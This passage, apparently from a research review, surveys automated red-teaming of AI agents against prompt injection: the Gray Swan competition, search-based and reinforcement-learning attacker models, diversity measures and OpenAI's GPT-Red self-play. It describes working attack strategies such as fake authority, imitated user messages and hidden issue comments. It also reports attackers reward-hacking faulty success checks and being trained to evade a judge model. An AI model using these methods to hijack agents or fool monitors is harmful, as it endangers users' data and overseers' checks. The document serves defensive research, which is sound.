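Varying how an attack reaches the model matters because training in one setting may not carry over to another. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic trained a model to recognise injections in tool results, and early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text a user had pasted.

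Many variants will be near-copies, and removing exact duplicates does not catch them. Dziemian and colleagues discarded repeated attacks by comparing MD5 hashes, short fingerprints that change completely if one letter changes. They later compared the remaining successful attacks by their embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. The largest cluster contained 63 attacks with minimal differences, all from one participant.

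If a vendor set aside a random fifth of its attacks for testing, about 13 of those 63 would go into the test set and about 50 into training. The model could then pass the test by recognising the template. The vendor should first group near-copies, then assign each whole group to either training or testing. Holding out an entire setting or goal, as in the table, makes the test harder. The vendor needs attacks from other sources to find out whether the model also resists other methods.

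### Sources of attacks

Outside reports are useful because the attack worked on a real product, with its harness and default settings. But a vendor receives only what finders choose to send, and they have little reason to send ten variants if the vendor, like Anthropic, pays only once per underlying cause. The vendor also has to consider whether the finder agreed to let it use the report for training.

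Paid red-teamers can produce variants on request and test a product before release, but their time is expensive. They can also miss strategies that an automated red-teamer finds, as OpenAI reported of its own system.

Attacks observed in the wild, such as the 43 that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub, show what criminals want and where they put the attack text. But these attacks can be weak; when the 43 were replayed against five models, four resisted all of them. Such attacks are therefore more useful for choosing goals and settings than for testing a strong model.

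Research papers are easy to convert into tasks because they explain their methods, but attackers can read them too. Their accompanying benchmarks can also be narrow. Damianakis and Psounis sorted injection techniques into six classes and found that the agent benchmarks researchers usually use to evaluate defences cover only two to four of them. Attackers facing a live defence relied far more on fake formatting, disguised text and social pressure than the attacks in researchers' collections do.

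Competitions supply attacks in much larger numbers, and record which ones worked.

### The public competition

Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems, ran the competition over three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. The UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. According to Dziemian and colleagues, 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (about 3.2 per cent) succeeded. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to cause the harmful action and leave no sign of itself in the agent's final answer.

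Attacks succeeded against every model, with an attack success rate (ASR) per attempt ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded most often against tool-calling agents (4.8 per cent) and least often against coding agents (2.5 per cent). These rates look low partly because they include every trial by every contestant. Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, or 35 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all of them.

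Dziemian and colleagues then ran a sample of 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had originally worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had originally worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. This suggests that a vendor can learn more from a few attacks that work on a robust model than from thousands that work on a weak one, although 44 attacks is a small sample and a few skilled contestants disproportionately influenced the results.

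The rates are for models without the protections of a finished product, because the organisers asked for vendors' filters to be switched off. Most models also ran without extended reasoning, and vendors have since released newer models.

Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. The British and American government institutes received everything. The public received the test scenarios, which are now a benchmark called IPI Arena, along with 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models.

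### Searching from known attacks

A vendor that already has some attacks can use an ordinary language model to look for more, without first training an attacker model by reinforcement learning. The model picks a known method, writes an attack for one test case, runs it on the target and uses the result to plan its next attempt. These systems differ mainly in where they get their methods and how much they keep from earlier attempts.

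*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes attack methods from research papers. One agent searches an academic database for recent work on jailbreaks, scores each paper for novelty and reported success, and writes code for the promising methods. It tests each method on a sample of harmful requests and reworks any that succeed less than 30 per cent of the time. The attack library started with four attacks designed by people, and the agent added eight.

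A second agent takes a request that the target should refuse, looks up which methods and combinations in this library worked on similar requests, and rewrites the request accordingly. If a judge model finds the target's answer harmless, the agent tries another method.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 240 harmful requests and four chat models from 2023 and 2024. It succeeded on 96 per cent of the requests with Mixtral-8x7B, 82 per cent with Llama-3.1-70B, 69 per cent with GPT-4o and 28 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It needed 9 to 16 model calls per request, plus 82 to build the library. A rival system, AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded on 76 per cent with GPT-4o but used about 60,000 calls in preparation. All of these attacks were jailbreaks, so the results are only weak evidence of how well the approach would find prompt injections against current agents.

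The system's record of past results helped it more than the attacks it added through reading. Without that record, its ASR on GPT-4o fell from 69 to 43 per cent, and choosing methods at random reduced it to 12 per cent. On Llama, the system reached 75 per cent with only the four original attacks, seven points below its result with the full library. Zhou and colleagues also tested the best combinations separately, and one pair of the original attacks reached 83 per cent, so by ASR alone, repeating one combination throughout the benchmark looks as good as using a system with twelve methods.

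*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes PIMiner, which searches for prompt injections and builds its library from its own experience. For each test case, a router selects up to three strategies. The attacker, by default Claude Opus 4.7, writes an injection and examines what the target did. If the attempt failed, it works out why and tries again, up to ten times. It also reads notes on earlier cases in the same batch.

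After each practice batch, another agent sorts the successes by the mechanism that made them work, ignoring differences in wording. It adds a new strategy only when no existing one describes the mechanism, and it records where each strategy failed. PIMiner "trains" by writing these strategy files, so no model's weights change.

PIMiner updated its library while attacking four target models on 40 cases from AgentDojo and IPI Arena. Wang and colleagues then froze the library and tested it on 51 other cases with nine targets, including the original four. The table shows how often at least one of ten attempts succeeded against four of the nine targets.

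| Target | IPI Arena (21 cases) | AgentDojo (30 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.2% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.9% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8% | 3.3% |

Both figures for Opus 4.5 represent a single case. Wang and colleagues also report that PIMiner's first attempt succeeded in 28.6 per cent of IPI Arena cases against Sonnet 4.5, compared with 1.0 per cent of attempts by people in the competition. This comparison favours PIMiner because it had already practised on Sonnet 4.5 and on other scenarios from the same benchmark, and because the human figure is an average over every attempt by contestants of all abilities.

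To see what the memory contributed, Wang and colleagues removed parts of it and tested PIMiner on four models it had not practised on. The library and the batch notes together raised the average ASR by 19.8 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attacker, and by 17.8 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Removing either one lowered the ASR. The router mainly saved money. It cut the text the attacker had to read by 43 per cent with Haiku, where the ASR fell by 1.2 per cent, and by 61 per cent with Sonnet, where the ASR rose by 7.5 per cent.

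PIMiner's practice cost about $20 in fees for the target models, not counting roughly $127 worth of Claude use that a subscription covered. Wang and colleagues put the fees for training an attacker by reinforcement learning at more than $100 for a target such as GPT-5, so PIMiner's saving depends partly on having the subscription.

The finished library describes seven strategies, but two of them supply about 80 per cent of its examples. One presents the attacker's action as a required step in a procedure, and the other imitates a message from the user.

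### Measuring diversity

Suppose an attacker model succeeds in all ten test cases, using the same text in nine and something unrelated in the tenth. The attack success rate (ASR) is 100 per cent, but a vendor that trains on the results has only two different attacks to learn from. Damianakis and Psounis use several measures that can reveal this lack of variety.

Two of the measures compare embeddings of the attacks. The tester first replaces the goal and any names with placeholders, so that attacks don't count as different just because their goals or names differ. The average distance over all pairs is 0 if all the attacks are identical. If unrelated texts have a distance of 1, the average in the example is 0.2, because only 9 of the 45 pairs differ.

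The Vendi score turns the same information into an effective number of distinct attacks. It equals exp(−Σ λ ln λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the pairwise similarity matrix after each entry is divided by the number of attacks. Ten unrelated attacks would score 10, and ten identical ones would score 1. In the example, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, which gives a score of about 1.4.

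Embedding measures are easy to inflate, since changing capital letters or adding an irrelevant opening changes a text's embedding without changing the attack method. Technique coverage avoids this problem. Testers label the techniques in each successful attack and count how many techniques from a fixed list succeeded at least once. The result depends on the list, and a technique that worked once counts as much as one that worked 100 times. Damianakis and Psounis therefore also report the Jaccard distance between two attacks, which is the share of their combined techniques that appear in only one of them. If one attack uses techniques A and B and another uses B and C, they share one of three techniques, so the distance is two thirds.

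Diversity also affects how far a vendor can trust a good test result, because a real attacker needs only one method that works. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted an adaptive attacker in 60 per cent of cases over 150 attempts. When the testers restricted the attacker to imitating a new turn in the conversation, the model resisted in only 36 per cent of cases. The unrestricted attacker could have used the same technique but evidently had not explored it fully.

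### Searching for different attacks

Damianakis and Psounis built AutoPI to find attacks that differ from one another. It works through PIAtlas, their taxonomy of ways to construct an injection, with six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. For each test case, AutoPI first tries a fixed attack, then has a model write one short line for each sub-technique. A judge model diagnoses why attempts failed, and AutoPI writes three more versions of each failed line in the same style. The search stops at the first success and can make up to 529 attempts per case.

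Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with other systems on AgentDojo, using Qwen3.6-35B as the target. The others included PIMiner, with Qwen instead of Claude as its attacker, and Climbing the Hill, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning.

| System | Cases broken | Techniques that worked, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, tried once | 10.4% | 5 |
| AutoPI, one line per sub-technique | 24.4% | 26 |
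| AutoPI, full search | 42.9% | 31 |
| AutoPI, rewriting only the standard attack | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 |

Each system's success rate is measured using no more compute than AutoPI's full search used. The technique counts for PIMiner and Climbing the Hill come from longer runs, which gave those two systems more chances to produce different techniques.

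Removing the rewriting from AutoPI's search makes it break fewer cases and find fewer techniques. Removing the sweep through the taxonomy instead makes it break many more cases but find only 20 techniques. Climbing the Hill has the highest success rate, but more than 99 per cent of its successful attacks include a claim of authority.

The coverage score favours AutoPI because it is based on the same taxonomy that guides AutoPI's search. When Damianakis and Psounis tested for this by comparing 98 successes from each system, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. On the embedding measures, which don't use the taxonomy, PIMiner was level with AutoPI under one embedding model and ahead under another over all cases. AutoPI led under both models on cases that the standard attack could not break. Its attacks also shared the fewest techniques, with an average Jaccard distance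 of 0.75, compared with 0.60 for PIMiner and 0.33 for Climbing the Hill.

Claude Opus 5.5 assigned the labels, but its safety filter blocked some of the attacks. The count omits about 10 per cent of PIMiner's successes and almost none of AutoPI's, so PIMiner may have used more techniques than the table shows.

AutoPI's advantage is less clear in other tests. On IPI Arena, its full search succeeded in 14 of 41 cases, compared with 16 for PIMiner and 15 for Climbing the Hill. On a sample of 97 AgentDojo cases against Claude Haiku 5.5, it succeeded in six, while the standard attack alone succeeded in four. Damianakis and Psounis describe AutoPI's success rate on this sample as 20 to 50 per cent higher than its rivals', which is a difference of one or two cases.

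They did not train a model on AutoPI's attacks, so it is unknown whether training on its varied set would protect a model better than training on a larger but more repetitive one. A vendor with a robust model would also have few successful attacks to train on, since AutoPI found those six against Haiku 5.5 in about 44,500 attempts.

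## Training an attacker model by reinforcement learning

PIMiner and AutoPI search for attacks without changing any model's weights. A vendor can instead train the attacker model. The research systems RL-Hammer, PISmith and AutoInject do this against a fixed target. All three use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning also commonly used to train models to reason about mathematics.

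### One training step

In the GitHub example, with the coding agent as the target, one training step works like this:

- The attacker model receives a goal (close the old request) and an insertion point (the body of a new issue).
- It writes several candidate texts, say eight.
- The training software puts each text into a fresh copy of the simulated project and runs the agent on the developer's request for a summary.
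- A program checks whether the old request is closed. The candidate earns a reward of 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't.
- The software compares the eight rewards and adjusts the attacker's weights, so that texts like the successful ones become more probable and texts like the failures less probable.

GRPO makes the comparison by calculating an advantage for each candidate:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

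Suppose one of the eight texts succeeds. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The successful text has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about +2.65, and each failed text has an advantage of (0 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about −0.38. The update pushes the attacker strongly towards the successful text and slightly away from each of the others.

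| Successes among eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

If all eight texts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the eight runs of the agent. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

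Standard GRPO also limits how much one update can change a text's probability, and it penalises the attacker for drifting from the language model it started as.

### Why strong targets are hard to learn from

How many groups contain a success depends on how often the untrained attacker succeeds. If each text has a 25 per cent chance of succeeding, about 90 per cent of groups of eight include at least one success. At 0.1 per cent, fewer than 1 per cent do. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained RL-Hammer on 310 attacker goals. One pass through those goals would produce about 280 useful groups at the 25 per cent rate, and two or three at the 0.1 per cent rate.

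The attacker started as Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. Before training, it succeeded in 25 of 100 test cases against another copy of the same model and in none of 100 against GPT-4o. Training with plain GRPO raised its success rate against the copy to about 60 per cent but left it near zero against defended models. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) point out in *PISmith* that an attacker's trainers cannot start with easy problems, as they could when teaching a model mathematics, because the target and its defences set the difficulty.

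A low success rate is hard to interpret. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) used GRPO to train an attacker to jailbreak GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and the attacker succeeded on 94 per cent of requests. New attackers trained against two hardened versions succeeded on 1 per cent, and on none of the 15 requests used in their training. The hardening may have worked that well, but an attacker that never received a reward would produce the same figures, however many weaknesses remained.

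### Adding an easier target

RL-Hammer's main remedy is to train the attacker on a weak model and a strong one together. Training on the weak model first failed because the attacker became too specialised and still earned almost no reward after switching to the strong one. But Wen and colleagues noticed that, midway through training on the weak model, the attacker occasionally wrote attacks that worked on both. Joint training lets it build on those attacks as soon as they appear.

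The reward depends on which models an attack breaks. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), which used RL-Hammer to test a defence, weighted the strong target three times as heavily as the weak one, so an attack gets a reward of 0.25 for breaking only the weak model, 0.75 for breaking only the strong one and 1 for breaking both. If two of eight attacks break the weak model and none breaks the strong one, each of the two gets an advantage of +1.73, so the attacker can still learn. If a third attack then breaks both models, it gets +2.50, and the other two drop to +0.19.

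Wen and colleagues also removed the penalty for drifting from the original model, since the attacker model doesn't have to stay good at anything else. Even a small penalty made the attacks noticeably weaker.

The RL-Hammer evaluation used 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which the agent has only two tools, one for the user's task and one that the attacker wants it to use. The table compares attackers trained on each target with the best of three simpler options: two ready-made prompts and the untrained Llama model.

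| Target and release year | Best simple attack | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 3% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 3% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 5% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 0% | 77% |
| GPT-5 mini (2025) | 0% | 92% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 0% | 72% |

The paper reports that RL-Hammer succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time against every target, but its figures for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are lower. InjecAgent is also close to a worst case, since the agent has so few tools. On AgentDojo, where the agent can use every tool in the environment, RL-Hammer succeeded 51 per cent of the time against GPT-4o and 26 per cent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models couldn't always do what the attacker wanted. When the attacker's instruction came directly from the user, GPT-4o carried it out only 63 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40 per cent.

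All of these targets are now at least a year old. *Heads of Security* (2026) reports that RL-Hammer reached a 40 per cent success rate against a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Luna, at low reasoning effort. The same paper shows that including an easier target in training does not always help the attacker learn to beat a defended one. In one run, the attacker's success rate in training rose to 98.4 per cent against the easy target but only 3.2 per cent against the defended one.

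### Encouraging variety and rare successes

PISmith trains the attacker against the strong target alone. Yin and colleagues found that plain GRPO fails against this target even when the attacker occasionally succeeds. The attacker copies the few texts that worked, so its output becomes repetitive and it is less likely to find other attacks that work. As this happens, entropy drops, which means the attacker spreads its probability less evenly over possible next words.

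PISmith therefore adds an entropy bonus, which is largest when successes are rare and applies only when entropy falls below a set level. Without that limit, the attacker would drift into writing random words.

PISmith also multiplies the advantage of a success when successes are rare. Suppose the multiplier is at most 5 and falls to 1 once half the texts succeed. With one success in eight, the multiplier is 4, so the success's advantage rises from +2.65 to about +10.6, while each failure's stays at −0.38. If there are no successes, the multiplier has no effect, and only the entropy bonus can help.

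Yin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter attacker on 100 question-answering examples. Their main target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, a 2025 open model built to resist prompt injection. The table gives averages over 13 reading benchmarks.

| Attacker | Success per attempt | Cases broken within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 5% | 13% |
| PISmith without the entropy bonus | 9% | not reported |
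| RL-Hammer | 48% | 70% |
| PISmith without the extra weight | 57% | not reported |
| PISmith | 87% | 100% |

A vendor that had tested this target only with plain GRPO would have concluded that it was almost immune. The comparison with RL-Hammer is less certain, because Yin and colleagues ran both systems themselves with their own attacker model and training data. On InjecAgent, the two systems had nearly the same success rate against the same target, at 99 and 98 per cent of attempts.

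On AgentDojo, PISmith succeeded in 62 per cent of attempts against GPT-4o mini and 24 per cent against GPT-5 nano, small models from 2024 and 2025. It had trained on one of the benchmark's four groups of tasks, and the test included that group. Adding tasks from a second benchmark to the training raised its success rate against GPT-5 nano to 52 per cent, so the lower rate was partly due to narrow training.

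### Comparing failed attempts

AutoInject, the method in *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026), gives the attacker feedback even when every attempt fails. It uses a second model, GPT-4o mini, to judge whether each new attack looks more likely to succeed than the best one so far, and converts that judgment into a score between 0 and 1. The reward combines this score with whether the attack succeeded and, where the attacker can tell, whether the agent also completed the user's task. Eight failed texts usually get different rewards as a result, so their advantages are no longer all zero.

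The attacker is a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that writes a suffix to add after a plain statement of the attacker's instruction. It starts over for each AgentDojo pair of user task and attacker goal, and is limited to 260 evaluations per pair. The table compares its results with the best of six ready-made attacks.

| Target | Best ready-made attack | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 23.6% | 58.0% |
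| GPT-4.1 nano (2025) | 20.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5 nano (2025) | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), banking tasks only | 5.7% | 12.6% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B (2025), hardest tasks only | 3.1% | 21.9% |

Some of the improvement comes from making many attempts. On the banking tasks, Chen and colleagues tested a version that had neither weight updates nor comparisons and just kept the best of many samples. It succeeded in 90.5 per cent of cases against GPT-4.1 nano, compared with 97.7 per cent for the full system. Learning mattered more against GPT-5 nano, the harder target, where this version reached 17.4 per cent and the full system 36.6 per cent. Removing only the comparisons from the full system lowered its success rate against GPT-5 nano to 25.0 per cent, and removing only the weight updates lowered it to 19.4 per cent.

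On the full benchmark, GPT-5 nano completed 90 per cent of users' tasks while under attack, compared with 80 per cent without an attack. Repetition probably explains this increase too, though Chen and colleagues attribute it to the part of the reward for completing the user's task. AutoInject keeps trying until both the attack and the user's task succeed, which gives the agent extra chances at the user's task. On the banking tasks with GPT-5 nano, the version without training or comparisons preserved the user's task just as often as the full system.

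Another way to avoid a long run of failures is to start from attacks that already work. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) shows its attacker three example jailbreaks in every round, drawn at first from a collection of known ones. It also scores each answer from 0 to 1, so a partly harmful answer earns partial credit. A vendor could easily use reported attacks as examples, though the attacker may then write attacks that closely resemble them.

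### Cost and transfer

With Wen and colleagues' settings, RL-Hammer writes eight texts for each of 310 goals and repeats this 40 times, for a total of 99,200 texts. Each text has to run against at least two targets. AutoInject allows up to 260 evaluations per pair, or almost 247,000 over the 949 pairs in the full benchmark.

These budgets affect which system looks best. *AutoDojo* (2026) first compared RL-Hammer and PISmith with its own attack at equal budgets, then trained the two systems for longer, as their creators had. Both improved against nearly every defence on GPT-4o mini, and PISmith improved substantially. A defence that withstands a briefly trained attacker may therefore fail against one trained for longer.

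A trained attacker may also be of little use against the next model. The RL-Hammer attacker that broke GPT-5 mini in 92 per cent of cases never succeeded against GPT-5. The one trained on GPT-4o succeeded in 56 per cent of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash, which it had not been trained against, but in only 1 per cent against GPT-5. A vendor that releases a new model may therefore have to train an attacker again. OpenAI tried to reduce this problem with GPT-Red, which trains against many defenders at once.

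Chen and colleagues compared how well attacks from AutoInject and RL-Hammer transferred from GPT-5 nano to other models. AutoInject did significantly better on four of five targets when both the tasks and the goals varied, but the test used only eight task-goal pairs. RL-Hammer did better on GPT-5 nano itself, where its successes came from the two banking pairs, the kind of task it had trained on.

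### Collapse onto one style

GRPO as described so far rewards successful attacks, whether or not they are new. Once one style works, attacks in that style get most of the positive advantages, so the attacker uses it more and other styles less. If all eight texts then succeed in that style, every advantage is zero, and training gives the attacker no incentive to look for a second weakness.

Wen and colleagues found that an RL-Hammer attacker tended to use one pattern for every goal. One attacker put the same polite sentences before and after each instruction, and anyone could reuse those sentences without the attacker model. Training again from a different random starting point could produce a different pattern, so training several attackers is one way to get variety. Chen and colleagues found an odd repeated word in AutoInject's suffixes that worked on up to 70 pairs against Gemini 2.5 Flash.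 They traced the word to examples in the attacker's prompt.

Wen and colleagues added a reward for diversity. Attackers rewarded for using different words varied their capitalization and phrasing, while those rewarded for distance between embeddings put an irrelevant question before the same core text. Success rates stayed at 97 per cent or higher and diversity scores improved, but reading the attacks showed that the method had hardly changed.

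A diversity measure that wasn't used in training can reveal some of this. The attacker rewarded for using different words reduced the word overlap among its attacks from 0.56 to 0.02, but their embedding similarity rose from 0.65 to 0.72. A second measure can also mislead, as when a judge model rated the attacks with irrelevant questions as almost completely different from one another.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks for collapse by comparing the attacks' methods instead of their wording. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. Software then reduces thousands of these descriptions to a short dictionary of strategies. Another model rates how fully the dictionary explains attacks from an outside source, and He and colleagues rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1. If the attacker keeps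 finding new methods, the rating should rise during training.

For RL-Hammer, the rating levelled off at about 0.20 with Qwen3-4B as the target and 0.35 with Llama-3.1-8B. For PISmith, it stalled or fell after the first two readings, despite the entropy bonus. The attacker from He et al., which gets extra reward for successes that its dictionary cannot explain, reached about 0.60 and 0.77. The test somewhat favours that attacker, because the attacker's reward uses the same kind of rating, and all the outside attacks came from one family.

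Collapse matters to a vendor that wants to train on the attacks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69 per cent of the training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33 per cent. When He and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the model on each set of attacks, the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 cases against the model trained on PISmith's set and 11 of 40 against the one trained on RL-Hammer's. Their other three comparisons differed by only one or two cases, and one of them favoured PISmith. A higher attack success rate therefore doesn't guarantee better training data, but these results are too few to show that it usually produces worse data.

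### Exploiting a faulty success check

An attacker model can also earn rewards for attacks that don't work. Suppose the check in the GitHub example searched the agent's summary for a statement that the old request was closed. The attacker could learn to make the agent write that statement without closing anything. The reported success rate would rise, and the vendor would fill its training set with useless attacks.

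The closest documented cases involve secondary rewards. Wen and colleagues wanted RL-Hammer to mark where each attack began and ended, because its texts otherwise became extremely long. When they gave a small separate reward for correct marking, the attacker mainly learned to earn that reward and rarely broke the target. They fixed this by rewarding an attack only if it succeeded and had the right format. The method of He and colleagues similarly gives a bonus for new strategies only when the attack works, so the attacker cannot earn it by writing nonsense.

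Judge models are riskier as success checks than programs that inspect what the agent did. Wen and colleagues trained one attacker to avoid detection by GPT-4o mini, and the share of its attacks that the judge caught fell from 85 per cent to zero. Although evasion was the goal of that training, the result shows how thoroughly training can exploit a judge's weaknesses. Yin and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to decide whether PISmith's attacks had succeeded on the 13 reading benchmarks. PISmith did not necessarily fool it, and the AgentDojo results don't depend on it because that benchmark checks what changed in the simulated environment.

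A vendor can detect a faulty check by replaying a sample of winning attacks and applying a second check that the attacker never trained on. For the GitHub task, the second check could look at the list of open issues after each replay. The vendor can also run the original check on issues that contain no attack, none of which should count as a success. Reading the highest-scoring attacks is still worthwhile, especially after a sudden jump in reward, since that is how Wen and colleagues discovered what their diversity rewards had produced.

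## GPT-Red: training attacker and defender together

An attacker that trains against a fixed target stops learning once one style of attack works every time. If the target trains too, it learns to resist that style, and the attacker has to find another. OpenAI used this arrangement, called self-play, to train GPT-Red, an attacker model that it announced on 15 July 2026 and keeps for internal use.

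According to *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the system began as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. OpenAI trained it with about as much computing power as it used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues do not give the amount, but they believe this is the largest published safety run of its kind.

OpenAI's earlier attackers were much smaller. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Beutel, Xiao, Heidecke and Weng, describes attackers the size of GPT-3.5 that trained against GPT-4 Turbo. Beutel and colleagues believed they were the first to automate red-teaming for indirect prompt injection.

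### What the attacker can change and see

In each training task, GPT-Red can edit one tool response or a few files that an outsider could plausibly have supplied. In the GitHub example, it could write the body of the new issue but could not change the developer's request or a privileged file such as AGENTS.md, where users leave standing instructions for coding agents.

GPT-Red usually gets the user's latest message and the original text it will edit. It can also try drafts on the defender a limited number of times. Sometimes it then gets a full record of what the defender did, often with log-likelihoods, which show how probable each piece of the defender's output was. A stranger filing an issue on GitHub has none of this, so the limits on GPT-Red's editing are more realistic than the limits on its information.

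Programs and judge models check the attacks, and invalid ones earn no reward. For example, an attack may have to match the format of the tool response it replaces or stay below a certain length. Without these checks, GPT-Red could earn rewards by changing things no outsider controls. Wallace and colleagues say they examined the checks and found them highly effective, but they report no error rate.

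### Turning ordinary tasks into attack tasks

OpenAI already had a large collection of tasks for training its models to do useful work. To convert one into an attack task, the training software interrupts the defender at a tool call, lets GPT-Red edit part of the result, and lets the defender continue. The defender must still finish its original task, so the software can check both whether the attack worked and whether the user got what they asked for. As OpenAI adds new kinds of training tasks, it can convert those too.

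The converted tasks include:

- browsing, where GPT-Red edits the text of one website
- email and calendar connections, where it edits a message or an event description
- calls to developers' own functions, where it replaces one function's output
- coding, where it edits selected files or a tool's output.

Its goals include sending out simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting a directory.

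GPT-Red can also attack through images, using OpenAI's image generator. It might fill a banner advertisement in a screenshot or replace a document that the defender retrieves. A replacement has to keep the facts the user needs, so the defender can still do the original task. In one example, GPT-Red forged a coffee shop's receipt and put a web address for receiving stolen data in the design.

Another group of tasks covers jailbreaks, with a judge scoring how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful possible one. GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, attacks spread over several messages, and images than on single text injections.

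### One round of self-play

If the GitHub example were a training task, one round would go like this:

- The training software picks the task, with its conversation and files, and a defender.
- It chooses an insertion point (the body of the new issue) and a goal (close the old request), and shows GPT-Red what it is allowed to see.
- GPT-Red drafts attacks, tries them on the defender and submits one. The software discards the trial runs.
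- The software checks that the attack and the task are valid. An invalid attack gets a reward of 0.
- It inserts the attack into the issue and resumes the defender's run from there.
- It checks whether the old request is closed and whether the developer got a summary, and calculates a reward for each model.
- Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The rewards are asymmetric, which means that one model's failure is not always the other's success. If each reward were all or nothing, the possible outcomes would be:

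| Old request | Summary | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Delivered | 1 | 0 |
| Closed | Missing | 1 | 0 |
| Still open | Delivered | 0 | 1 |
| Still open | Missing | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, neither the defender nor GPT-Red gets a reward, because the summary is missing. This keeps the defender from learning to refuse everything, and it gives GPT-Red no incentive to write text that merely stops the agent from working.

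### How GPT-Red tests its drafts

GPT-Red has a terminal and a tool for querying the defender. It saves a draft attack as a file and sends the file's location to the tool, which inserts the draft into the task and runs the defender. The tool returns a record of the run, with feedback from judge models. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again.

GPT-Red can also write programs that test many draft attacks at once. In one published example, the defender had to report the first car brand mentioned in a message. GPT-Red wrote a script that tried five wordings five times each. Four of them produced the wrong answer every time, and the fifth produced it once. GPT-Red submitted one of the four, and it worked.

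### IH-Challenge

Wallace and colleagues ran many of their controlled experiments on IH-Challenge, an earlier OpenAI collection of training tasks. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) designed it to teach models the instruction hierarchy, which ranks whose instructions take priority when they conflict. The system message ranks highest, followed by the application's developer, the user and tool outputs.

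Guo and colleagues define the hierarchy mathematically. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions at rank i, counting down from the top. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

If the system message tells the model to keep a PIN secret and the user asks for the PIN, the model can't follow both instructions, so it ignores the user's. This user is attempting a direct prompt injection, in which the attacker writes to the model instead of hiding text in content the model reads.

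Taken literally, the rule would not have protected the old request on GitHub, because the two instructions didn't conflict. The developer asked for a summary, the hidden comment contained an instruction to close an issue, and the agent could do both. The indirect tasks for GPT-Red use a stricter standard, under which the defender should ignore malicious instructions in tool output and complete the user's task.

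Each IH-Challenge task has a high-ranking instruction, a blank for a lower-ranking message and a short program that checks the response. The instructions are simple, such as to answer in a particular format or never to reveal a PIN, so a failure usually means the model followed the lower-ranking message instead. In some tasks, a harmless request looks forbidden, and refusing it counts as a failure.

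The checking programs can still be wrong. One task banned symbols and pictograms, and an attacker model asked the defender to reply in Chinese. The program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguities like this.

Guo and colleagues used the tasks to train GPT-5 Mini. An attacker with frozen weights filled in each blank after testing drafts on the current version of the defender.

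| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness to people who adapted their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour in general safety tests | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Success on harmless IH-Challenge requests | 79% | 100% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1, an older model | 71% | 66% |

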